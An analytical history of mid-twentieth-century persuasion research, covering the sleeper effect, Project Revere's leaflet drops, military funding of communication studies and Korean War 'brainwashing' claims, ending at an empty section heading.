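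Gillig and Greenwald (1974) identified this change of standard in *Is It Time to Lay the Sleeper Effect to Rest?* By a sleeper effect, the Army researchers had meant that a message became more persuasive with time. Later researchers accepted as evidence a shrinking gap in persuasion between trusted and distrusted sources, which can occur simply because people forget the trusted message. Gillig and Greenwald found that no laboratory study had reported a statistically reliable rise in persuasion over time for a distrusted source. The Army study had reported a rise, but only for some of its opinion questions, and its researchers gave no rule for predicting which ones. Even so, about three-quarters of the recent textbooks on Gillig and Greenwald's own shelves presented the effect as established.

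The researchers had wanted to use the sleeper effect to study how people reject arguments, not to attack it, but they could not produce it in seven experiments at Ohio State University. Participants watched videotaped messages on health, such as an attack on the widespread use of penicillin. In some experiments the distrusted source was a "nature therapist" hostile to modern medicine. Of the 656 people in the analysis, 273 received a message from a distrusted source and gave their opinions soon afterwards and about two weeks later. Their average opinion hardly changed. With that many people, the researchers had a 95 per cent chance of detecting a rise of half a point on their 15-point scale. Agreement with trusted sources fell significantly among people who had not seen counterarguments beforehand.

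### The conditions in which it appears

Gillig and Greenwald accepted that the effect might exist in conditions nobody had yet tried. *The Sleeper Effect* (Capon and Hulbert, 1973) had already concluded from earlier studies that it appeared only in restrictive designs and among people with particular personalities. Greenwald then joined a team that spent years looking for conditions that reliably produced it, and *In Search of Reliable Persuasion Effects* (Pratkanis, Leippe and colleagues, 1988) reports 17 experiments.

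In the first 16 experiments, people read many short messages on a computer in a single session, so the delay was measured in screens rather than weeks. Five of 26 tests showed a significant sleeper effect, compared with about one expected by chance. In four of those five, the reason to distrust the message came after it. But when the team repeated three of the successful experiments, none of the repeats showed the effect. Trusted sources were more persuasive in the first 12 experiments, but this advantage disappeared when the researchers asked participants to write down the best argument in each message.

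The last experiment copied a 1978 study by Charles Gruder and colleagues that had found a strong effect. Students read a long article against the four-day working week and underlined its main points. They also read an editor's note saying that new research had shown the article's conclusion to be false, and rated the writer's trustworthiness. Interviewers telephoned them six weeks later. Agreement with the article had risen significantly among students who read the note after the article, but not among those who read the note first. Only 8 per cent could recall what the note said.

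Pratkanis and colleagues concluded that a sleeper effect is reliable when people pick out an article's main arguments, then read a note giving a reason to doubt it, and then immediately judge the source's trustworthiness. They suggested that the article and the note both lose influence over time, but the note loses it faster. This would explain why the order matters, which Hovland's explanation did not. These conditions also make the effect much less general, since soldiers watching an Army film met none of them.

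*The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion* (Kumkale and Albarracín, 2004) combined 72 data sets from 24 reports. The table gives the average change in opinion between the first measurement and a later one, in standard deviations, with the range that the data reasonably allow. The last two rows split much of the evidence in the second row by people's reason for doubt.

| What people received | Change over time | 95% range |
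|---|---|---|
| A message from a trusted source | −0.21 | −0.27 to −0.15 |
| A message and a reason to doubt it | +0.08 | 0.03 to 0.13 |
| No message | +0.08 | −0.02 to 0.20 |
| A message and a note disclaiming it | +0.22 | 0.13 to 0.31 |
| A message from a distrusted source | +0.02 | −0.04 to 0.08 |

People who received a message and a reason to doubt it moved 0.08 SD towards its conclusion, as did people who received no message, so on average there was no delayed persuasion. The textbook version of the effect, in which the source is distrusted, was the weakest, at 0.02 SD.

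In the most favourable conditions, when attentive readers saw the reason for doubt after the message, the rise averaged 0.25 SD, or about 6 points on a 100-point scale with an SD of 25. The effect is probably real, but the evidence for it is narrow. Only ten datasets combined a topic that mattered to the readers with a reason for doubt that came last. They came from three reports, one by Kumkale, Albarracín and a colleague, and eight of the ten concerned the four-day working week.

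In the same analysis, messages from trusted sources were no more persuasive than messages with no stated source, so the difference that Hovland and Weiss found probably came from distrust reducing persuasion. But immediately after a message they had reason to doubt, people were still 0.19 SD closer to its conclusion than people who had received no message. A warning about a source therefore gives useful but incomplete protection, even if there is no sleeper effect.

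Researchers still use the idea of the sleeper effect. *Nevertheless, partisanship persisted* (2021) cites it as a reason why readers might return to believing a false news story after seeing a warning. Seeing a warning resembles the conditions in which the effect has appeared when the warning comes after the story, but not when it is a label above the headline.

Researchers have also found it hard to derive rules from other message features they varied in the Yale manner. *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness* (2021) re-analyses many earlier reviews of experiments that compared two versions of a message. For each feature, it gives the average difference in persuasiveness and the range in which the next study's result would probably fall. It concludes that the differences are small and that communicators cannot count on them, even when researchers specify the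 conditions in which a feature ought to work. The Yale method can still show that a feature mattered in one experiment, but this doesn't tell a communicator whether it will matter in the next campaign.

### From opinions to behaviour

Hovland and Weiss measured students' knowledge and opinions, but not whether those who changed their minds about antihistamines went on to buy any. In *Behavioral Support for Opinion Change* (1964), Leon Festinger, a psychologist at Stanford University, reports that after a long search, with help from colleagues, he found only three studies that measured a change of opinion and then the behaviour it should have changed.

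The clearest of them concerned toilet training. Interviewers asked mothers of babies when training should begin, and gave half of them, chosen at random, a pamphlet that recommended waiting until the age of two. The table covers the 68 mothers who had begun training within about a year.

| Compared with the mother's first answer | Pamphlet | No pamphlet |
|---|---|---|
| Age she recommended straight afterwards | 2.3 months later | 0.2 months earlier |
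| Age she recommended after six months | 1.6 months later | 0.8 months later |
| Age at which she began | 1.2 months later | 2.0 months later |

The pamphlet changed opinions, and some of the change lasted six months, but it did not delay training. If anything, mothers who had read it began a little sooner relative to their first answers, although with 34 mothers in each group, Festinger did not treat that reversal as real.

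In the second study, factory foremen took a two-week course on treating subordinates with consideration. Afterwards they valued consideration more, but at work they were no more considerate than foremen who had not attended, and the most recent graduates were slightly less so. The third was an experiment by Janis and Seymour Feshbach on lectures about dental care. The most frightening lecture caused the most worry, but only 28 per cent of its listeners reported better brushing a week later, compared with 50 per cent after the mildest lecture and 22 per cent of students who had heard neither.

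Festinger's reading of the dental study is open to question. He counted worry about teeth as a change of opinion, which Janis and Feshbach had not done. All three lecture groups also reported more improvement than the control group, which suggests the lectures had some effect on behaviour. Festinger replied that the lectures might only have taught students the approved answers. He argued that psychologists had assumed, without testing it, that changed opinions alter conduct. He did not claim that they never do, and three studies would be too few to show that. He also suggested, without data, that a new opinion fades unless something in a person's surroundings changes to support it, because the circumstances that produced the old opinion are still there.

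### What advertisers took from Yale

Hovland's best-documented business connection was with AT&T, the American telephone company, and its research arm, Bell Laboratories. He was a consultant to both. Shepard, who worked at the laboratories, explains that executives wanted a small group of behavioural scientists because the company trained vast numbers of employees and dealt with even more customers. They chose Hovland for his earlier work in industrial psychology. He recruited two social psychologists, and when AT&T's personnel department and the laboratories disagreed about the group's purpose, he supported basic research. Bell Laboratories also gave him grants for experiments on how people form concepts. Advertisers had an obvious use for his persuasion research, but neither Shepard nor Janis connects his work with AT&T and Bell Laboratories to advertising.

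Herbert Krugman's work is a documented case of advertising research borrowing from the Yale programme. Krugman, vice-president of the New York company Marplan, gave the presidential address to the American Association for Public Opinion Research in 1965. The published version, *The Impact of Television Advertising* (Krugman, 1965), cites a 1957 Yale volume for Hovland's finding that the order of arguments matters more to people who have little desire to understand a subject. Krugman compared this with a much older finding that people who learn a list of nonsense remember the first and last items best. He had found the same pattern in people's recall of four television commercials in a row, and again when he re-analysed test scores for 57 commercials shown in groups of three. He inferred that viewers learn advertisements as they learn nonsense, without much involvement.

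Krugman used one of Hovland's results to build a theory that departs from the usual sequence of attention, opinion and action. He argued that repeated commercials gradually change which qualities of a product come to mind first, so that a shopper who used to think of a brand as reliable now thinks of it as modern. The shopper then buys it, and anything like a change of attitude appears only afterwards. Krugman therefore argued that opinion change was often the wrong thing to measure.

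Krugman's theory is plausible, but his evidence was about memory and does not show that anyone bought anything. He admitted that the industry had no significant body of research connecting advertising with attitudes and attitudes with sales, but he still maintained that television advertising worked. This position was convenient for someone in his business, because a campaign could fail to change attitudes and still count as a success.

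Krugman also mentioned "sleeper effects" in a single sentence, without a reference, and credited them to sociologists. His account only slightly resembles Hovland's, in which the audience distrusts a source and later stops thinking of it. Krugman's viewers have no particular distrust to lose, and they change when they reach the shop.

The case that Yale influenced copy-testing, the practice of trying out advertisements on recruited viewers, is even weaker. According to Krugman, by 1965 researchers from New York to Los Angeles were collecting "attitude change" or "persuasion" scores every day from captive audiences. Like a Yale experiment, the procedure used an assembled audience, a prepared message and a questionnaire. But Krugman does not trace it to Hovland, and companies had been paying for private marketing studies since the 1930s, before Hovland worked on persuasion. The two groups may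 have arrived at similar methods because they faced similar problems.

Krugman complained that the scores had "no demonstrated predictive validity", meaning that nobody had shown that commercials with high scores went on to sell more. He suspected that the tests themselves made people take commercials more seriously than they would at home. Hovland and Weiss had warned that their own results applied only to captive audiences and had asked for a repeat study in which people chose what to read. Krugman said a proper test of a campaign would keep the commercials out of certain cities and compare sales there with sales in similar cities that saw them. This required a client willing to pay and to leave some markets without advertising. He reported that some advertisers had begun to ask about such tests, but that the agencies were "ambivalent and unsure of their strength".

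## Project Revere and the Cold War contracts

While Hovland was building his programme at Yale, the American armed forces still relied on leaflets dropped from aircraft, a much cruder medium than film. Lowery and De Fleur put American output at about three million leaflets in the First World War and three billion in the Second. Leaflets can reach people whose government controls the press and radio, but an army cannot send interviewers behind enemy lines to ask who has read them.

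Most of the evidence came from prisoners. Edward Shils and Morris Janowitz, two American sociologists, used Allied interrogations to study why German soldiers kept fighting in 1944 and 1945. Schramm reprinted much of their 1948 article. Of 150 prisoners from October 1944, 65 per cent had seen Allied leaflets, and most of those said they believed them. Yet the group had fought stubbornly and included few deserters, if any. When 42 of the men explained what they meant, five said the leaflets had helped them and their comrades to surrender. Seven had felt powerless to act on what they read, eight thought no decent soldier would desert, and 22 implied the leaflets had mattered little in battle.

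Prisoners mostly remembered the leaflet themes that concerned their own survival. In four samples of men who recalled any theme, between 59 and 76 per cent mentioned the promise of good treatment, while no more than 8 per cent mentioned attacks on German leaders. Shils and Janowitz concluded that soldiers fought mainly out of loyalty to the small group around them. Propaganda helped once that group had broken up, mainly by telling isolated men how to surrender safely. Shils and Janowitz wanted readers to abandon "erroneous views concerning the omnipotence of propaganda".

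The two sociologists admitted that the studies fell well short of scientific rigour. Interrogators could question only prisoners, who may have been more willing than other soldiers to surrender and who had reasons to please their captors. There was also no comparable stretch of front without leaflets. In Normandy, up to 90 per cent of prisoners had read leaflets while German resistance was stiff, so the leaflets had not caused a general collapse of morale, though they could still have had a smaller effect.

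### An Air Force experiment on American towns

In 1951 the US Air Force hired Stuart Dodd, a sociologist at the University of Washington, to study leaflets under controlled conditions. The study, Project Revere, ran until 1953. *Project Revere*, a history by Friedman, a retired sergeant major, quotes Dodd's later summary of what the Air Force wanted. The Air Force had dropped more than two billion leaflets with "very little firm knowledge of their effect" and needed rules for how many to print, where and when to drop them, and what to write on them.

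Dodd had the more ambitious aim of finding a formula that would predict any social action from a few measurable factors, and his laboratory regarded the contract as a "coveted opportunity" to begin testing one. Reported figures for the budget range from $300,000 to $330,000, which Simpson ranks among the largest single investments in communication research in the decade after the war. Friedman repeats a claim that Revere was part of the CIA's search for mind control, but the only evidence he gives is that one liaison officer worked for the agency.

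The researchers could work as they chose as long as they studied leaflets. The leaders of the individual studies had all served in the armed forces and regarded the work as patriotic. Melvin De Fleur was one of them, so he was partly judging his own work in the chapter where he and Lowery present Revere as a milestone.

The team dropped leaflets on about 30 communities in five states. It expected a patriotic name to encourage people to take part, so it named the project after Paul Revere, who rode to warn of approaching British troops in 1775. In an early trial, the team dropped 55,000 leaflets on Salt Lake City, each printed with a question about what the finder would do if it were a warning of atomic attack. Residents sent back 3,940 of the attached postcards, or 7 per cent. The number of leaflets dropped is a poor guide to the number of people reached, because one person could pick up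 many leaflets, as did a nine-year-old who collected about 50 and sold them for a penny each.

### The coffee slogan

Getting people to talk about a message was much harder than getting them to pick it up. After several failed attempts, the team designed a study that gave residents a strong reason to pass a message on. A wholesaler supplied several hundred pounds of its Gold Shield coffee in return for publicity. In July 1951 interviewers posing as company representatives called on 17 per cent of the households in a town of about 1,000 people. They gave each household a pound of coffee and taught the occupants the slogan "Gold Shield Coffee; Good as Gold!" They promised another pound to every household that knew the slogan when the interviewers returned. A light aircraft then dropped 30,000 leaflets about the offer.

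When the interviewers came back, 84 per cent of the people they questioned knew a recognisable version of the slogan. If every household that had learned it from an interviewer still remembered it, about 81 per cent of the other households had learned it too. Because the researchers had just invented the slogan, they did not need a control group to show that it had spread.

But the conditions were extraordinarily favourable. Residents who knew the six-word message received a pound of coffee, coffee prices had recently risen, and some residents ran out of the back door to tell a neighbour while the interviewer was leaving by the front. The team's earlier failures are probably a better guide to how messages spread without a reward.

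The slogan stayed fairly accurate for the first two retellings and then grew shorter. "Good as Gold" survived better than the brand name. Some people reported "pot of gold" or a rival coffee's slogan, and several insisted that they had heard the slogan on the radio, although no station had broadcast it.

Accounts of the procedure differ. According to Lowery and De Fleur, the leaflets did not reveal the slogan and the interviewers waited three days. According to a 1965 paper that Friedman quotes, the leaflets carried the first half of the slogan and the interviews took place two days after the start. If the second version is right, conversation does not account for all of the 84 per cent, and the loss of the brand name is more surprising because residents had seen it in print. Neither account reports whether anyone liked the coffee better or bought more of it afterwards.

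### How many leaflets are enough

Revere's largest controlled test compared similar towns that received different amounts of the same message, a design similar to the one Krugman later recommended to advertisers. In a pilot study, 18 per cent of residents had learned the message by the end of the first day with one leaflet per person, 32 per cent with four, and 55 per cent with sixteen.

For the main test in 1953, the researchers chose eight towns in western Washington with populations between 1,015 and 1,800, and randomly assigned each town a different number of leaflets. The leaflet warned that an enemy raid could silence radios, telephones and newspapers, and that aircraft might then drop official instructions. It asked people to pass on spare copies and mail back a prepaid postcard. Local newspapers and broadcasters agreed not to mention the drop. Three days after the drop, interviewers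 visited every other household and asked what the leaflet had said. Two judges independently decided whether each answer showed knowledge of the message.

| Leaflets per person | Knew the message | Value from the formula | Mailed the postcard |
|---|---|---|---|
| ¼ | 25.2% | 25.2% | 3.5% |
| ½ | 37.4% | 34.0% | 4.8% |
| 1 | 30.1% | 42.9% | 5.9% |
| 2 | 44.1% | 51.7% | 9.2% |
| 4 | 63.4% | 60.6% | 14.8% |
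| 8 | 71.8% | 69.4% | 24.0% |
| 16 | 82.4% | 78.3% | 21.8% |
| 32 | 87.9% | 87.1% | 23.0% |

The formula came from nineteenth-century research on the senses, which had found that doubling the strength of a light or sound does not double the sensation. The Revere team assumed that a town would behave in a similar way. The gain in knowledge would depend on the proportional increase in leaflets, so each doubling would add the same number of percentage points. If *p* is the percentage who know the message and *r* the number of leaflets per person, then

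*p* = *a* log₂ *r* + *b*

The constant *b* is the percentage at one leaflet per person, and *a* is the gain from each doubling in leaflets per person. In the eight towns, *b* was 42.9 and *a* was about 8.8. Four leaflets per person are two doublings, so the formula gives 42.9 + 2 × 8.8, or about 60.6 per cent.

Lowery and De Fleur treat the result as support for the formula. If the formula were correct, chance would produce a mismatch this large about 7 per cent of the time, so the data do not clearly contradict it. But the researchers had chosen *a* and *b* to fit these same eight towns, and they did not then predict the result in a ninth. The formula also fails outside the range they tested, since at 128 leaflets per person it predicts that 105 per cent of residents would know the message. And returns would diminish even without a law of sensation, because many of the extra leaflets would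 reach people who already had one.

Each number of leaflets was tested in only one town, so any peculiarity of a town can look like an effect of the number of leaflets. Residents of the town with one leaflet per person learned less than those in the town with half as many. In the town with eight per person, a civil defence group decided on its own to help the test succeed and urged residents to return their postcards. The formula fitted the postcard data badly, which Lowery and De Fleur attribute to that town. They may well be right, but the episode also shows how much one energetic local group could matter compared with the number of leaflets.

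The practical lesson, that extra leaflets brought diminishing returns, is better supported than the mathematics. The lightest drop used about one leaflet for each person who learned the message, and the heaviest used about 36. Otto Larsen, who wrote up the test for the Air Force in 1954, recommended between four and eight leaflets per person. Going from eight leaflets per person to 32 raised knowledge by another 16 points, but the share of residents who mailed the postcard did not rise.

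### What the leaflets did not test

Both experiments measured how far a message spread and how well people remembered it. The postcards also measured behaviour, but an easy one, because returning a prepaid card to one's own side carries no risk. Nobody had to change a conviction, and the residents had no reason to resist a civil defence notice. The German soldiers, by contrast, had been reading messages from the enemy, and even those who believed the leaflets seldom acted on them.

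A smaller Revere test came closer to measuring persuasion. The team dropped 28,000 leaflets with 28 different messages on Monroe, Washington, a town of 1,556 people, asking residents to give blood. According to Friedman, appeals to help servicemen worked better than appeals to bank blood for later use, but he gives no figure for how many more people gave blood than would have without the leaflets.

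Dodd continued to pursue general laws, and in 1958 he published an article called "Formulas for Spreading Opinions". De Fleur and Larsen published *The Flow of Information* the same year. According to a table that Lowery and De Fleur reprint from the book, 424 people received the message from someone else, 86 in conversation and 338 by being handed a leaflet. Half of the adults who were handed a leaflet got it from a relative. Children were more likely than adults to know the message, and they seem to have picked up leaflets and carried them home. These findings are useful, but they describe eight small American towns and do not establish a general law of communication.

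The team had planned to repeat its tests in places such as Japan, Korea and Spain, but the repeats never took place because the Air Force reorganised its psychological warfare research. Larsen wrote that "the limits of their generalization are not known". Other project documents were less cautious. Friedman summarises a non-technical report that advises designing leaflets to attract children, on the grounds that governments that punish people for reading leaflets are always more lenient with children, who can then inform the adults. The Washington tests provided no evidence of how enemy police would treat a child, and the risk would have fallen on families who did not know about the advice. The drops produced this advice for use against foreign civilians as well as teaching civil defence officials how to warn Americans.

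### Military money and the choice of questions

Dodd did not name the sponsor in his first report on Revere in *Public Opinion Quarterly*, the field's leading journal. According to Simpson, the Air Force treated its sponsorship as classified, and it was acknowledged only in later accounts. The secrecy was incomplete, since *Newsweek* had reported in August 1951 that an Air Force plane dropped the Salt Lake City cards. But readers who don't know the sponsor cannot allow for its interests, and the same difficulty arises when an AI company tests its own model.

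Simpson uses Revere as one case in his argument that military and intelligence money shaped the questions American communication researchers asked. He cites a 1952 federal survey in which the armed forces supplied more than 96 per cent of reported federal funding for social science. Agencies with security missions spent $12.27 million that year, and other civilian agencies spent $280,000. Lazarsfeld's Bureau of Applied Social Research at Columbia University was deep in debt in 1949, and by 1950–51 military and propaganda contracts made up about 75 per cent of its budget. The survey centre at the University of Michigan received 99 per cent of its revenue from federal contracts in its first full year.

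The same people often advised the military, ran foundations and received grants. In the late 1940s a Defense Department committee oversaw about $7.5 million of social research. Charles Dollard, president of the Carnegie Corporation, headed the committee's panel on morale and psychological warfare. Carnegie had paid for the books on Stouffer's and Hovland's wartime research. Hovland sat on the panel, and Lasswell was a paid consultant. Simpson contends that this network favoured studies of how governments and companies could use the media to influence people, to the detriment of research on communication as an exchange between equals.

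Simpson gives an example of undisclosed funding from 1952, when the research director of the Voice of America, the government's foreign broadcaster, edited an issue of *Public Opinion Quarterly* on international communication. It included an article by Charles Glock of the Columbia bureau on how to study a country's sources of news and opinion. The State Department had paid for the work as part of an effort to influence opinion in Italy and the Near East, but the journal presented it only as the bureau's work. Schramm then reprinted it for students. Simpson calls this a "tacit deceit", although Schramm disclosed part of the connection in his foreword, which explains that the collection began as training material for new employees of the United States Information Agency, the government's overseas propaganda service.

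The 96 per cent figure covers only reported federal money in a single year and leaves out companies and foundations. By 1959 security agencies were spending $13.9 million on social science and civilian agencies $41.4 million, though Simpson warns that a large aeronautics budget concealed further military work. Michigan's federal clients included the Federal Reserve Board, which wanted surveys of economic attitudes, so dependence on federal money did not always involve the military. Simpson denies there was a conspiracy and writes that the surviving data are "too sketchy to permit final answers" about how much each influence mattered.

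In his favourable review, *How ideas are shaped*, Martin (1994) regrets that the book makes no comparison with other countries. Such a comparison might show whether communication research developed differently where armies paid for less of it. Without one, it is hard to know what American researchers would have studied if the military had not funded them. They would probably still have studied persuasion to some extent, because foundations and companies were paying for that research before the war.

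Simpson makes a much stronger case that funding influenced which questions researchers studied than that it influenced their answers. He argues that the money encouraged work on "those aspects of scientific truth" that suited the sponsors, not that researchers falsified results. He does not compare sponsored and independent studies of the same question, which he would need to do to show that funding shifted the results. Revere's main findings were not especially favorable to leaflets, since they showed that heavy drops were wasteful and that people garbled even a six-word message.

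Schramm's work in Korea is more troubling. In 1950 the Air Force sent him and two colleagues there to interview refugees from communist rule. They produced a classified study, an article for *Public Opinion Quarterly*, and a popular booklet of atrocity stories that the government had translated into several languages. Readers have good reason to check the article closely because the same trip served both scholarship and propaganda, but this does not show that anything in the article was wrong.

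### The same advice for different sponsors

Pooley gives a different account of the Columbia bureau, in which the sponsors kept changing but the main conclusion changed little. Lazarsfeld had advised educational broadcasters that the mass media need help from personal contact, and during the war he and his colleagues applied this advice to morale. In 1945 he offered it to supporters of what became the United Nations, recommending careful audience research so that appeals for international cooperation would not backfire.

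The American Jewish Committee then paid the bureau to test propaganda against prejudice. Researchers interviewed 350 people who had read a comic book called *There Are No Master Races*. It did not improve their attitudes, and it reinforced the bigotry of some. Tests of a cartoon strip mocking a bigot named Mr Biggott were equally discouraging, because many readers missed the point and some prejudiced readers took the opposite meaning from it. By 1950 the bureau was surveying audiences in the Middle East for the Voice of America, and Lazarsfeld was presenting foreign propaganda as another opportunity to study personal influence.

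Pooley calls Lazarsfeld a "funding pragmatist". Lazarsfeld was interested in research methods and the psychology of decisions, and he used other people's projects to pay for that work. The bureau wrote a report for the client, then reworked the material into scholarly publications. Sponsors chose the subject and usually wanted to know whether a campaign would change people in the short run, but there is little sign in this history that they dictated the findings. The best evidence is the studies of prejudice, in which the bureau reported that the comic book had failed even though the committee had paid for it.

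However, this consistency does not prove the findings accurate, because the same team could have carried a mistake from one client to the next. The emphasis on personal contact rested partly on what voters said had influenced them, not on a controlled test. The conclusion that propaganda works only when it fits its audience also benefited the research bureau, since it meant that every campaign needed an audience study first. Pooley does not accuse Lazarsfeld of shaping his findings for this reason, and they may be right, but the advice he gave all his sponsors made his services more valuable.

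Project Revere, which was run outside the bureau, provides a partial check on Lazarsfeld's finding that personal contact can change votes. Its coffee study suggested that people pass on even a short message inaccurately in conversation, which Lowery and De Fleur take as a reason to doubt how much personal contact can add to a media campaign. The two findings are compatible because they concern different outcomes. A friend may change someone's vote while getting the candidate's policies wrong. A sponsor who wanted people to follow exact instructions would have needed Revere's result more than Lazarsfeld's.

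Pooley suggests that a researcher's indifference to the topic may increase a funder's influence, because a researcher with no strong views about what to study has little reason to resist the client's framing. Lazarsfeld was indifferent to the question of whether a campaign worked in the short run. When he and his colleagues moved on to other work, the journalism schools that took over the field inherited that question.

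## Korean War "brainwashing" and the fear of irresistible persuasion

During the Korean War, Americans began to overstate an enemy's power to persuade, as Creel, Bernays and many who came after them overstated their own side's. The journalist Edward Hunter introduced the word "brainwashing" in 1950 as a translation of a Chinese phrase. According to *On ‘modified human agents’*, a history of Cold War neuroscience, Hunter claimed that Russian and Chinese psychologists had combined modern technology with Ivan Pavlov's work on conditioned reflexes to manipulate minds.

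Events in the prison camps made the claim believable. Colonel Frank Schwable and other captured American airmen publicly confessed to waging germ warfare. After the 1953 armistice, 21 Americans and one Briton refused to go home. Brainwashing gave the American government a convenient way to explain the confessions without conceding that they were true.

### How many prisoners collaborated

*POW The Fight Continues After the Battle* (Defense Advisory Committee on Prisoners of War, August 1955) counted 7,190 captured Americans, of whom 4,428 survived. The public heard much wilder figures. *Brainwashing in Korea* (Press, 1957), a New Zealand newspaper report, quotes Colonel John Booth, an Air Force surgeon, as telling a civic club in North Carolina that about 70 per cent of the captured soldiers had become traitors and that about half of 8,000 prisoners had simply lain down and died, mostly of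 "broken hearts". The official death rate was 38 per cent. *The Long Road Home* (Davis, 2000), a history published by the Pentagon, attributes the deaths to winter marches, hunger, cold, sickness and mistreatment, with despair hastening only a few.

A more durable figure came from Eugene Kinkead's October 1957 *New Yorker* article, which was based on the Army's analysis. Harrington (1958), in *American Troops in Korea*, quotes the article's statement that one prisoner in three "was guilty of some sort of collaboration with the enemy" and its report that Army psychiatrists had found nothing that "could properly be called brainwashing". Readers could therefore conclude either that a generation of soldiers was weak or that the enemy's methods were ordinary, and the first conclusion proved more popular. Kinkead expanded the article into a book, *In Every War But One*, which Kirkus Reviews praised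 as a clear-eyed account of "wholesale collaboration". Davis thinks the book probably did more than any other to establish the prisoners' bad reputation.

Much of the disagreement comes from differing definitions of collaboration. *The Code of Conduct* (Wolters, 1971), a thesis by an Air Force officer, repeats the one-in-three figure but also reports that over 70 per cent cooperated to some degree. It summarises an Army study in which Julius Segal examined the records of 3,323 returned soldiers. The table compares these figures with the official ones.

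| What counts | Americans |
|---|---|
| Refused to return home | 21 men, about 0.5% |
| Chargeable with serious offences against comrades or country | At most 192 men, 4% |
| Conduct questioned in the first screening | 565 men, 13% |
| Recommended for court-martial or dishonourable discharge (Segal's study) | 15% of returned soldiers |
| "Some sort of collaboration" | 1 in 3 |
| Cooperated to some degree | Over 70% |
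| Told interrogators more than name, rank, number and date of birth | Nearly all |

Time's *Collaboration in Korea*, a review of the sociologist Albert Biderman's book *March to Calumny*, gives examples of trivial cooperation by prisoners. A man who chose a second helping of food had told his captors more than his name and number, and prisoners wrote home on the only paper available, which was printed with doves of peace. Biderman blamed the claim that one in three prisoners collaborated on military officials who wanted to prove that the Army needed more discipline. *Brainwashing* (1957), an article in the *Journal of Social Issues*, concludes that nobody could ever determine the number of collaborators, because it was so hard to decide which acts counted as collaboration.

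The Defense Department's committee, made up of assistant secretaries and retired senior officers, had an interest of its own, and it called its figures "reassuring". Only one returned prisoner in 23 was suspected of serious misconduct, it said, while one American in 15 had been arrested at some time. The comparison is weak because it sets a lifetime of arrests for any crime against a few years of captivity. The committee had better historical evidence that the prisoners in Korea were not the first Americans to help their captors. In the American Civil War, about 3,170 Union prisoners joined the Southern forces and about 5,452 Confederate prisoners joined the Union army.

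Prisoners' refusals to go home are also poor evidence that the communists were especially skilled at persuasion, since far more prisoners refused to return to the communist side than to the United Nations side. According to HistoryNet, some 14,704 Chinese and 7,900 Korean prisoners held by the UN side rejected repatriation, compared with 359 prisoners held by the communist side, 335 of them Korean. These numbers do not measure either side's persuasive skill, because many of the Chinese had served in the Nationalist army before the communists absorbed them, and anti-communist prisoners had used violence to control some compounds.

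### What the government's researchers found

The armed forces and the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) paid for the research that corrected these claims. Edgar Schein, a psychologist and captain, interviewed returning prisoners for the Army, and Biderman studied captured airmen for the Air Force. Harold Wolff and Lawrence Hinkle, two physicians at Cornell University's medical school, worked at the CIA's request and used information from former prisoners and former communist interrogators.

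None of them found a secret science. In *Communist Interrogation and Indoctrination*, Wolff and Hinkle observed that "brainwashing", a reporter's term, had "caught the public fancy", and that attempts to define it scientifically had only made it seem more esoteric. They traced the interrogators' methods to older police practice. Isolation, lack of sleep, cold, hunger and unrelenting questioning could exhaust almost anyone, and an exhausted man might sign a statement he knew was false. The Defense Department's committee found that the captors had not drugged prisoners, because withholding food or sleep worked as well and was more practical.

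The Chinese programme in Korea was mostly compulsory schooling. Political officers lectured, ran discussion groups and made prisoners write their life stories, which interrogators searched for inconsistencies. The Chinese separated captured officers from enlisted men and removed anyone who emerged as a leader, which made organised resistance difficult. They also rewarded cooperative men with food, tobacco or mail, though not reliably. In his 1961 book *Coercive Persuasion*, Schein called the much-feared programme "really more of an intensive indoctrination".

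The indoctrination produced useful propaganda but very few believers. Schein, in *Brainwashing*, put the ideological conversion of prisoners of war at "virtually none" and explained most collaboration by the need to survive. The committee called the share of sincere converts "infinitesimal", and Biderman counted 12 among some 4,000 men. Of 78 men whom the captors put under various forms of duress to confess to germ warfare, 38 signed confessions and 40 did not.

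The strongest evidence of real conversion comes from Chinese prisons, where the authorities held several hundred Western missionaries, businessmen and other civilians. Some shared a cell with Chinese prisoners who were further along in their own "reform" and who pressed them day and night, for weeks or months, to confess. Schein estimated that perhaps no more than 50 Westerners went through the full process. A few kept their new beliefs after release, several wavered, and others later wondered how they could have believed what they had said. Schein concluded that a genuine change required both a prisoner already disposed to it and an unusually effective prison. The prisons had far more control over their inmates than the US Army had over recruits watching "The Battle of Britain", but they seldom produced lasting believers.

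The researchers disagreed about who gave in. Segal compared 238 "participators", who had been recommended for court-martial or dishonourable discharge over their conduct, with 138 "resisters". More than three-quarters of the participators had suffered little or no threat or physical abuse, and 92 per cent had responded to promises of reward, compared with 10 per cent of the resisters. The two groups did not differ reliably in age, schooling, religion or rank. Biderman thought that the more serious collaboration often came from men who had resisted hardest, provoked more punishment than they could bear and then given in. Both may be right, because Segal studied soldiers while Biderman knew the airmen best, and the captors wanted confessions from airmen badly enough to use force.

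All of these studies relied heavily on men who had just come home and might face a court-martial, so the men had good reason to emphasize duress and deny having believed anything. The studies also had no control group of equally hungry and frightened prisoners who heard no lectures. They therefore can't establish how much of the collaboration the indoctrination caused, although they can show that few men returned as communists, since that was visible in how the men lived afterwards.

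Corrections spread less widely than the original claims. *Brainwashing the cybernetic spectator*, a study of 1960s cinema, notes that the experts themselves admitted they had little influence on the popular idea of brainwashing. That idea also affected officials. The CIA's *Brainwashing from A Psychological Viewpoint*, a paper from the agency's files, complains that the term was being applied to everything from mass education to the treatment of individual prisoners, and that it was itself "anxiety producing".

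### The CIA's own programme

In April 1953 Allen Dulles, the director of the CIA, gave a speech on Soviet "brain warfare". Three days later he approved MKULTRA, a secret programme of research on controlling human behaviour. It funded about 150 projects involving drugs, hypnosis and psychiatry, at a cost usually estimated at $10 million or more. The CIA hid its role from many of the universities and hospitals that did the work. Bunk's *Brainwashing Has a Grim History That We Shouldn’t Dismiss* notes that some of the people who received drugs did not know they were subjects. *Ewen D. Cameron*, a German-language article on the psychiatrist's career, reports that a Senate hearing in 1977 revealed he had taken CIA money. Some of his former patients later sued the American government or the agency.

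The programme found no reliable way to control anyone. Its head, Sidney Gottlieb, wrote in the early 1970s that such work had less and less relevance to secret operations. The CIA destroyed most of the files in 1973, so no one can now check what each project found. Wolff, who had helped to show that the communists had no special technique, then led a foundation through which the CIA paid for research to find one.

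### The popcorn experiment

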